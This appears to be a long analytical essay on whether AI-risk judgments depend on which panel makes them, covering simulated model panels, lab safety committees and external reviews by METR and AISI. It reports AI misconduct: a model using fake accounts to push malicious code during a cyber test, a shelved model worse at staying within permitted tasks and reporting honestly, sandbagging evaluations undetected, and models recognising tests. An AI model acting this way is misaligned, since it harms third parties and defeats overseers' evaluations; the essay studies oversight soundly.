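Human experts are expensive, so few researchers can afford a second panel. With language models, they can run one for a few dollars. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave five copies of a model different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy read the evidence and wrote an estimate with reasons. Another copy, acting as mediator, summarised the answers without naming anyone, and the five then estimated again.

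Lorenz and Fritz first tested whether such panels could estimate something with a known answer. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. Panels of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that the models understand test scores, but weaker evidence that they can judge how much harm a score implies, which is the question that divided the two human groups.

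They then repeated the pilot study on malware. The final averages of the two human groups differed by 16.6 points across the five exercises, including the two experts who left early. GPT-5.1's panel differed from group A by only 5.0 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's panel differed from group A by 12.8 points and was usually higher.

Compared with group A alone, GPT-5.1 would look like an excellent substitute for human experts. But the two human groups were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1's panel must have been at least 11.6 points from group B, and its estimates would look much too high by that group's standard. The study can't establish which verdict on the model is right, because nobody knows which human group was right.

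### Changing the persona and changing the model

Lorenz and Fritz ran the ransom questions with several combinations of personas and models to find out what makes model panels differ. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same model were 2.4 points apart, while estimates from the same persona on different models were 4.8 points apart. After feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

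Feedback therefore removed most of the disagreement within each panel but left the disagreement between the models' panels almost unchanged. Before feedback, the variation within a panel was half as large as the difference between models, so it gave at least some idea of the uncertainty. Afterwards, it was about a ninth as large as the difference between models. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round answers and by comparing different models, instead of by the final spread.

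Herding was visible in one case, the ransom question. According to the evidence provided, 30 percent of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The human experts had estimated the average among victims who pay, but four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, the average over all victims.

One Claude persona had read the question as the humans did and estimated $575,000 for the least capable AI. The mediator then reported that the panel's average was $254,000 and that one expert was "notably higher". The persona cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier, though it had received no argument against its reading. The GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its estimate and suggested that the others were mixing up two quantities.

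When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona on both models began with an estimate within 6 percent of $550,000. The disagreement had been about what the question meant. Comparing the two models would not have revealed the problem, since most personas on both had made the same choice. It was discovered because a human panel had answered the same question and the models' reasoning was available to read.

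The largest differences were about the number of attacks, and clearer wording would not have removed them. The table gives the panels' median final estimates for the most capable AI. The third row is the product of the first two, so it is only a rough total.

| | No AI | GPT-5.1 panel | Human panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 27 | 30 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 310 | 400 | 900 |
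| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 12,000 | 157,500 |

One model's estimates imply that AI would multiply the number of attacks by about 4, and the other's imply about 79. Every final answer from both models' panels mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market. The panels differed on how much those obstacles would hold back the gangs, and their written reasons do not explain why.

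Murray and colleagues had also tried simulated experts on the ransom scenario, using a third model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. Two models from the same developer thus differed from the same human panel in opposite directions, although the researchers had also given them different instructions. Replacing human experts with a model makes the choice of panel less visible, and for estimates of quantities that choice may matter more than before.

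Rerunning the malware study with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69, so a hundred reruns would cost about $170. That would be enough to estimate the standard deviation among the model's panels to within roughly 16 percent, whereas with only two human panels, the standard deviation among human panels is almost unknown. Because the reruns would use the same model, personas and evidence, they would also isolate the part of panel dependence that comes from chance events in a discussion. Nobody can do this with people, because they remember the first meeting. The result would apply only to GPT-5.1, though, and human panels may be more or less sensitive to chance events.

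### Mixed groups and groups of clones

Navajas, who ran the auditorium experiment on small groups, later tried a similar design on language models. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports an experiment with small, cheap models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone. Groups of three, one from each company, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree, after which each model answered alone again.

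In one task, models estimated the number of plastic discs in a photographed jar. The average of a group's three first estimates was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and the group's consensus by a factor of about 2.5. Individual models' typical error fell from a factor of about 3.0 to 2.5. Models that saw one another's numbers without discussion also improved, but by less. Students in Gürçay and colleagues' study likewise benefited from exchanging reasons.

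The models also rated 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, which had chosen half of them for talks and rejected the other half. Here too, the groups' consensus was modestly closer to the conference's decisions than the average of their first ratings was. This task measured accuracy against the decisions of a human panel, and another panel would have chosen different papers for talks.

The models also predicted group winners and knockout matches at the 2026 football World Cup before the matches took place, so they could not have memorised the answers. Deliberation again produced better forecasts than averaging independent ones. There were only 44 forecasts, but forecasting is closer to a risk panel's work than counting discs is.

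These gains depended on mixing the models. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tried groups of three copies of one model on the discs and the papers, and these groups did not benefit from deliberating. Murray and colleagues had found a similar result in 2025. When they let five personas on one model see each other's estimates and answer again, the quality of the estimates did not change significantly, so the researchers dropped the second round.

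The two results are consistent with Lorenz and Fritz's study, in which differences between personas disappeared. Copies of a model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so they catch few of one another's errors. Calling one copy a malware analyst and another a compliance officer changes the style of their answers more than the knowledge behind them.

Even mixed groups can lose information once they agree. On 82 of the 100 papers, the models' private ratings after discussion repeated the group's consensus, so collecting them added almost nothing. An organiser would have to keep the models' first ratings to know how far the group had disagreed. In the auditorium experiment, by contrast, people's private answers after discussion were more useful than the consensus.

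Using more models does not guarantee more independent opinions either. In research published in May 2026, nine language models acting as judges together carried only about as much information as two independent votes. If *n* judges' errors all have the same correlation *r* with one another, their average is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judgments. For nine judges to be worth two, *r* must be about 0.44. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be worth about 2.3, so an organiser would gain far more from finding a few judges who make different mistakes.

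## Safety committees inside AI laboratories

Panels inside the companies that build the models make the most directly consequential judgments about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first framework for such judgments in 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The published rules specify who makes the final decision much more clearly than how their advisers deliberate.

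### Who decides

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the leaders who accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice also appoint its members and chair, for renewable one-year terms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, allows outside experts to advise the group on a release but doesn't require the group to consult them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* announced a separate council to advise on the boundary between useful capability and misuse, starting with cybersecurity.

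A committee of OpenAI's board oversees safety decisions. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported in 2025 that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, led the four-member committee, which could halt a release. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security.

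At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which must discuss whether the company's models have crossed any thresholds. Other employees, and usually outside experts, comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report, and Anthropic publishes a redacted version every three to six months.

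The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* named three internal councils that could approve the company's response when a model came close to a threshold. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, led one of them. Microsoft's framework from the same month gave the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, who would receive the test results and a recommendation. Either company may have changed its rules since.

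None of these frameworks requires members to write down their own estimates before they discuss a model, though some committees may do so anyway. Without such records, nobody can tell whether the members' estimates converged, which way they shifted or whose argument changed them.

### What the tests on Astra settled

OpenAI's decisions about Astra show where it stopped relying on tests and began relying on judgment. When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical ability, it did not name the people who reached this conclusion or give any individual estimates.

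By September it had more evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, Astra also attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, finding a way to run commands on a computer whose browser opened a single file and a way to give an ordinary user account full control.

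The table compares this evidence with the wording that OpenAI had to apply.

| Wording | Evidence | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds unknown flaws and develops working attacks | It did both | Very little |
| It can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system | Whether it could also attack many other systems |
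| It does so "without human intervention" | Experts led the assessments | Whether anything they did counted as help |
| Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its refusals | Whether the other 8.5% is acceptable, given the other safeguards |

Two competent panels would probably agree on the first three rows. Browsers and operating systems are among the best defended software in common use, so success against both is good evidence about weaker targets. The last row leaves more room for disagreement, and the release depended on it. Astra's refusal rate was much better than its predecessor's 59 percent, but that rate does not measure the damage the remaining requests could do. A panel would have to estimate how many attackers would keep trying, how many the other safeguards would stop and what the rest could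 achieve. Experts in the ransomware study disagreed most about such quantities.

### The shelved model

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the launch had been due in October and that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it kept to the tasks it had permission to do and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

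This decision was about the model's behaviour more than its abilities, but it had a similar structure. Tests could show that two scores had fallen, but somebody had to decide whether the fall mattered enough to cancel a launch. If a new model only had to do no worse than the last one, two panels with the same results would almost always agree, unless the difference was small enough to be due to chance. If it had to meet an overall standard of good behaviour, one panel might have cancelled the launch and another approved it with closer monitoring.

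The decision is evidence that company insiders don't always find a reason to release. But it is little help in estimating how often they are too lenient, because narrow decisions to go ahead, unlike cancelled launches, usually don't make the news.

### Members with the same employer

Two panels inside the same laboratory should reach judgments more like each other's than like an outside panel's, because their members share an employer. The most relevant evidence comes from the medical panels, whose members tended to favour the procedures they performed themselves. The Vioxx committee is a closer parallel, because members with ties to the manufacturers mostly voted for the drug, and every employee on a laboratory's own committee has a similar tie to the laboratory.

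The direction of this effect is harder to predict in a laboratory than in a hospital. Employees may want their company's model to succeed, but people who choose to work on AI safety may also be more worried than other experts. The size of the effect in laboratories is also unknown, since nobody has compared employees' ratings of an AI model with those of equally informed outsiders.

Employees also know the system best, which is a serious reason to let them judge it. OpenAI's staff suspected that ExploitBench was unreliable for Astra and built a replacement, and an outside group that saw only Astra's perfect score might have missed the problem. Suppose insiders share a bias of 8 percentage points but their panels otherwise vary by only 6, while outsiders have no shared bias but their panels vary by 12. A single insider panel will typically be wrong by 10 points (the square root of 8² + 6²)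 and a single outsider panel by 12. If four panels of each kind meet and their judgments are averaged, the typical errors fall to about 8.5 points for insiders and 6 for outsiders. Insiders can therefore be the better choice when only one panel will meet, but not when several will.

Panels at different companies may also have more in common than expected. Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (2026) reports that the person who took over OpenAI's preparedness work in February came from a safety role at Anthropic. People who move between laboratories take methods and assumptions with them. This helps spread good practice, but it makes agreement between the laboratories weaker evidence.

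### One report for every reader

Anthropic's chief executive, its board, its trust and at least 200 employees all read versions of the same report. Having many readers protects well against visible mistakes. If each of 200 people independently has a 2 percent chance of noticing and reporting an error, the chance that at least one of them will is 98 percent. Having many readers protects much less against omissions from the report. In the Carter Racing exercise, separate groups get the same incomplete data, and most of them make the same bad decision.

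This finding transfers well to safety committees inside AI laboratories because it depends more on what people read than on who they are. A second committee would help little if it read the same report.

Models may now also distort the evidence that panels use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. The evidence comes largely from adversarial tests of this kind, and OpenAI says that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. But if a model hid its abilities, every panel would receive the same misleading scores. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and recommends that developers then examine whether the systems could have manipulated the evidence.

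Two honest accounts of the same results can give a committee different impressions. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to explain more about the limits of its behaviour tests, including that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. A committee that read only the earlier version could have been more reassured.

### Senior members, deadlines and repeated meetings

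None of the four frameworks sets a speaking order. In the grant-review experiment, a chair's remark about what a score of 4 meant led all three reviewers to change their scores. American drug advisers showed signs of herding when they voted aloud in turn. Both findings come from professionals doing realistic work, so they should apply reasonably well to a committee whose chair speaks first. But the grant reviewers did not work for their chair, and deference could be stronger where a senior colleague influences people's careers.

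Anthropic's procedure offers some protection against judgments that depend on who makes them, because employees send in comments before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. But the employees are commenting on a draft that already contains a conclusion, and only two people make the final decision. If individuals' independent estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of two estimates has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the average of ten about 6. The two executives' decisions will be more consistent if they give real weight to the experts' comments than if they rely on their own impressions.

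Deadlines limit how many arguments a committee hears, and in the earlier ten-argument model, panels that heard fewer arguments were more likely to move in opposite directions. The experiments on people support this only indirectly. Their discussions usually lasted minutes, and none gave similar panels different deadlines to test whether shorter ones increased disagreement. A committee with several days may hear all the main arguments and still lack time to run the test that would decide between them, as OpenAI did in early August.

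A stable committee has a different weakness, which is that it can repeat the same mistake across models. In the pilot study of hacking exercises, one expert carried a way of reading the evidence from earlier discussions into a later estimate. Vaughan described a similar process at NASA, which took years, and called it the normalisation of deviance. Suppose five models are each slightly above a threshold, and a typical panel has a 34 percent chance of missing any one of them. The chance of missing all five is about 0.5 percent if a new panel judges each model, but 34 percent if one committee judges them all and its leaning never changes.

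A safety committee that meets often can learn from its mistakes. The superforecaster teams worked together for long periods and did very well, but they also received regular scores on their forecasts. When a safety committee raises an alarm, staff run more tests and soon learn whether it was justified, but the committee may not learn that it wrongly cleared a model until after an accident. OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic tries to learn from less dramatic cases by requiring each Risk Report to reconsider certain decisions made since the previous one.

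Safety committees may soon have more to judge. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Somebody will have to judge whether each set of documents is good enough, and often it will be the same committee members.

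### What the threshold means

The evidence from other panels applies best to safety committees when it concerns vague wording, because the grant reviewers and cybersecurity experts also had to decide what their scales and questions meant. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's 2025 framework an improvement but "underspecified", and criticizes it for not specifying how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

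Written criteria narrow the committee's discretion. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. A low score on some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has one, so experts then examine the model more closely. The criteria therefore settle many easy cases, but hard cases still require judgment.

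Anthropic defines some of its terms numerically. For AI research to count as fully automated, for example, models must be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The Responsible Scaling Officer uses judgment to interpret the rest of the policy. Having one interpreter makes the company's decisions more consistent, but a different officer might interpret the policy differently. The same objection arose over facilitators in the earthquake studies.

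### Treating a threshold as crossed unless the company can rule it out

OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This precautionary rule is the best reply to the worry that judgments depend on which panel deliberates, because it can make an exact estimate unnecessary.

Suppose comparable panels put the probability that a model has crossed a threshold at 45 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points between panels. If the company acts only when the estimate is above 50 percent, two panels will often disagree about whether to act. If it acts whenever the estimate is 10 percent or more, they will disagree less than 1 percent of the time. The August decision on Astra may have been of the second kind. Experts who disagreed about whether Critical ability was likely could still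 have agreed that nobody could rule it out.

The rule also changes which cases are difficult. When panels' estimates average 10 percent, the panels will now disagree about half the time, whereas under the old rule nearly all of them would have agreed to do nothing. "Cannot rule out" also has no agreed numerical threshold, so one committee may consider a 2 percent chance small enough to ignore while another may not.

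Precaution also takes time and computing power, which gives a company a reason to relax it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, after the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. The company also estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Under this system, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. A deadline usually gives more influence to whichever argument people hear first, but here running out of time leads to the safer action.

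After treating the threshold as crossed, OpenAI still had to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient to release Astra. A precautionary finding about the model's abilities doesn't help answer that question. A company could declare a model dangerous out of caution and then be too easily satisfied with its safeguards.

### Disagreement inside the companies

A committee's written conclusion may hide objections, as Thiokol's did before the Challenger launch. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, and at least one person they can report to does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company promises to protect these employees from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.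 OpenAI finds possible safety incidents partly through employee reports.

An employee who disagrees with an estimate, for example by putting a risk at 60 percent when the report's figure is 40 percent, has no breach to report. At Anthropic, this kind of dissent belongs in the internal feedback, which goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer with the report, and later to the board and the trust. The policy does not require the company to publish this feedback, so outsiders cannot tell whether a conclusion was nearly unanimous or sharply disputed.

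Departing employees sometimes describe the pressures, but rarely in enough detail to reconstruct a decision. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter of constant pressure within the organisation to set aside what matters most, but did not describe a dispute over a particular threshold. Such accounts are evidence about a company's culture, but people who leave in protest are not a random sample of its staff, and those who stay have reasons to be discreet.

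No laboratory appears to have published a test in which two of its own panels judged the same model without communicating with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic each have several hundred people who could read a safety report, so either could run a small trial. Until one of them does, we can only guess how much a laboratory's judgments depend on the panel, based on studies of doctors, grant reviewers and a few cybersecurity experts.

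## External evaluators as a second panel

An outside evaluator that examines the same model or report is the closest thing a laboratory has to a second panel. Anthropic has asked for such reviews since 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) is a trial risk assessment released with two reviews, one by colleagues and one by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help.

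### Four questions about independence

An outside review is a replication only if its authors could easily have reached a different conclusion. That depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Did someone other than the developer choose the reviewers?
2. Could the reviewers collect evidence that the developer had not selected?
3. Did they reach a conclusion before reading the developer's?
4. Could they publish whatever they found?

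Reviewers who read only the developer's risk report will share its omissions, just as a second committee inside the company would.

If external evaluators read the developer's conclusion before forming their own, the two sides can look closer than they are. Suppose an evaluator working alone would put a risk at 30 percent, the developer puts it at 10 percent, and reading the developer's report moves the evaluator halfway, to 20 percent. The published gap is then 10 points instead of the 20 that two separate panels would have shown. The evaluator may have moved for good reasons, since the report contains evidence, but nobody can tell how much of the change came from that evidence rather than from seeing the developer's number.

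A veto on publication has a similar effect on the whole set of reviews. If evaluators disagreed with developers in 30 of 100 reviews and developers blocked half of those, readers would see disagreement in 15 of the remaining 85, or 18 percent.

### A shared verdict with different reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the danger of catastrophe from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's implications for cybersecurity.

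METR's review followed on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so Anthropic had selected all the evidence they saw, and they knew the company's conclusion from the start. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

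METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to alignment training and safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic supported its argument with eight main claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder kinds of misalignment. METR accepted the conclusion but doubted several of the reasons for it.

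This difference can matter a great deal for the next model. To cause a catastrophe, a model must be able to cause one, be misaligned enough to try, and get past the safeguards. The overall risk is the product of the three probabilities, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| | Able to cause a catastrophe | Misaligned enough to try | Gets past safeguards | Overall risk |
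|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, current model | 20% | 2% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Evaluator, current model | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Developer, next model | 80% | 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Evaluator, next model | 80% | 20% | 50% | 8% |

The two panels agree exactly about the current model. For a more capable model, their estimates differ by a factor of 20, although neither panel has changed its mind about alignment or safeguards. If only their verdicts on the current model had been compared, the result would have looked like a successful replication.

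A verdict that depends on a model's limited abilities also goes out of date quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of software task that AI models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR's review came out about three months after the July date to which its verdict applied. If the trend held, leading models could by then complete tasks nearly twice as long. Kinniment and colleagues also found that abilities were becoming harder to measure, so evaluators will have more difficulty showing that a model's limits still hold.

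Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A third group with only the public version might have judged the safeguards more favourably, only because it had not seen those examples.

### The same report and a different threshold verdict

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered another section of the August report, on the risk from AI that automates research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low in mid-July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. A developer's obligations can depend on whether it has crossed a threshold as well as on the overall risk, so agreement about the risk doesn't settle what the company should do.

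METR had much more evidence this time, including a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, but interpreting it still required judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. In medicine and peer review, panels disagreed most about cases near a cut-off, and this case looks close to one too.

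METR had been harsher about the previous report, from February, which put the risk from automated research at "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support that conclusion. The report's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had given the same answer, as many as 17 percent of their colleagues could have disagreed. METR objected here to the strength of the argument, which an evaluator can do without having a different estimate of the risk.

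### When two bodies assess the same model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

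AISI reported the incident on 4 August. On 23 October, it published a further report and Anthropic published its own assessment. XenoSpectrum writes that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training might have improved, or the newer models might have realised they were being evaluated.

Both sides accepted that behaviour in the tests had improved, so their disagreement is mainly a matter of judgment. It matters for the same reason as METR's disagreement with Anthropic. Better training should also improve behaviour outside the tests, but a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may not behave well elsewhere. Further experiments could narrow the dispute, for example by removing clues that reveal a test and checking whether the good behaviour continues.

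In an earlier case, different tests explain most of the disagreement. AISI and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, each tested OpenAI's o1 and published a joint report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, in December 2024. On the American institute's 40 public hacking exercises, o1 solved 45 percent and the best comparison model 35 percent. The British institute used 47 exercises, some of them private. On those at "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36 percent and the best comparison model 46 percent.

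o1 did better at hacking than its rivals in the American institute's results and worse in the British institute's. The institutes had used different exercises, and so few of them that a ten-point gap could partly be chance. A panel given only the American results might well have been more worried than one given only the British results. But the institutes published measurements together instead of separate verdicts on danger, so we can learn little from this case about whether their experts would have judged the same results differently.

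Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and METR looked at Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The title of a forum discussion, *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment* (2026), gives only half of Apollo's result. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because Opus 4.6 said it might be in a test so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments.

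METR saw the same problem. In its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly about how well the alignment tests could detect trouble in a model that may recognise them. METR still completed its review, but it had more evidence than Apollo got from its brief tests. METR (2026) also lists a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR gave an opinion and Apollo didn't partly because their evidence differed, and perhaps partly because they wanted different amounts of it. Under a precautionary rule like OpenAI's, Apollo's decision not to assess the model would itself be a reason for caution.

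### A safety case and its critics

Academic and independent reviewers have also examined a developer's argument without running new tests. Google DeepMind had published a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and its tests indicated that Gemini did not have both.

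*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the safety case. To avoid groupthink, each member read it alone and noted concerns before the group discussed them.

The external evaluators judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked the relevant abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. The same scores can therefore support different verdicts, depending on how far a reader generalises from them. The evaluators also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately doing badly.

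The team challenged the first step of the argument by pointing to accidents that caused damage without stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes of deploying bad code. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss falls short of the team's own definition of severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The team had to supply that definition because DeepMind's paper didn't give one, so the two sides may have been answering somewhat different questions, as the two panels of cybersecurity experts did.

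The disagreement is weaker evidence that judgments depend on the panel than it first appears. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a good way to find flaws in an argument, but a team with that aim would find flaws in most safety cases. They also held the safety case to the standard for deploying a model, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or only as research. An equally competent team with a neutral brief might have judged the safety case more favorably.

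None of these reviews fully meets all four conditions for independence:

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | Evidence | Saw the developer's conclusion first | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, on misalignment | METR, at Anthropic's request | Anthropic's internal report | Yes | Anthropic had a veto but did not use it |
| METR, on automated research | METR, at Anthropic's request | Extensive non-public data | Had access to it | Anthropic could remove confidential evidence |
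| AISI, on Mythos 5 | The British institute | Its own tests | No, for its August report | Published its own report |
| Barrett and colleagues, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | The reviewers' own project | Published material | Yes | DeepMind could comment on a draft |

AISI came closest because it ran its own tests and reported first. Even so, Anthropic had read the institute's account before writing its own.

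### What evaluators share

A formally independent evaluator can still share many influences with the companies it evaluates. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI laboratory staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and answers the title's question with "No". Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

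Gyges is right that METR would not meet an accountant's standard. But METR called one Anthropic report far from adequate and found that another did not support its conclusion, which would be unlikely if friendship were producing favourable reviews. The influence of shared ideas is harder to rule out. People who share offices and friends may also agree about which dangers matter and what counts as good evidence, and this could make their judgments too severe as easily as too lenient.

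The field is also small. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October review, used to work at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre from which METR grew and became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving joined the British institute from Google DeepMind. Henry Papadatos worked on both the review of DeepMind's safety case and the pilot study with two panels of cybersecurity experts. These ties aren't improper, since few people have the necessary skills. But if two panels' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the panels provide only as much information as 1.25 independent panels, by the formula for correlated judges.

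Shared tests also give evaluators a common source of error. If a model's training data includes the answers to a public set of exercises, every evaluator who uses the set will overestimate the model's capabilities.

Money is a smaller concern for METR than it once was. METR's *Updates* (2026) reports commitments of around $71 million over six months, which should make it easier to refuse work on poor terms. But money does not give METR the right to inspect a private company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

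METR and Anthropic also exchanged drafts while METR was preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR saw drafts of Anthropic's report and internal review, and both organisations revised their texts. This probably improved both documents, but it also made them less useful as separate opinions. When Anthropic later planned changes to its February 2026 report after reading METR's comments, METR (2026) partly addressed this problem by publishing both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers can compare the two as they would a panelist's first and final estimates.

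### Better access and its costs

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, according to a Japanese report, *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like access* (Akinai, 2026). The company also provides hardware and office space, and it cannot veto METR's risk analysis.

These terms give METR much better evidence and much more freedom to publish, but they put the evaluators closer to the people whose judgment they are supposed to check. An evaluator who works beside employees every day learns about problems that no report mentions, but also hears the employees' explanations of them, often before forming a view. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

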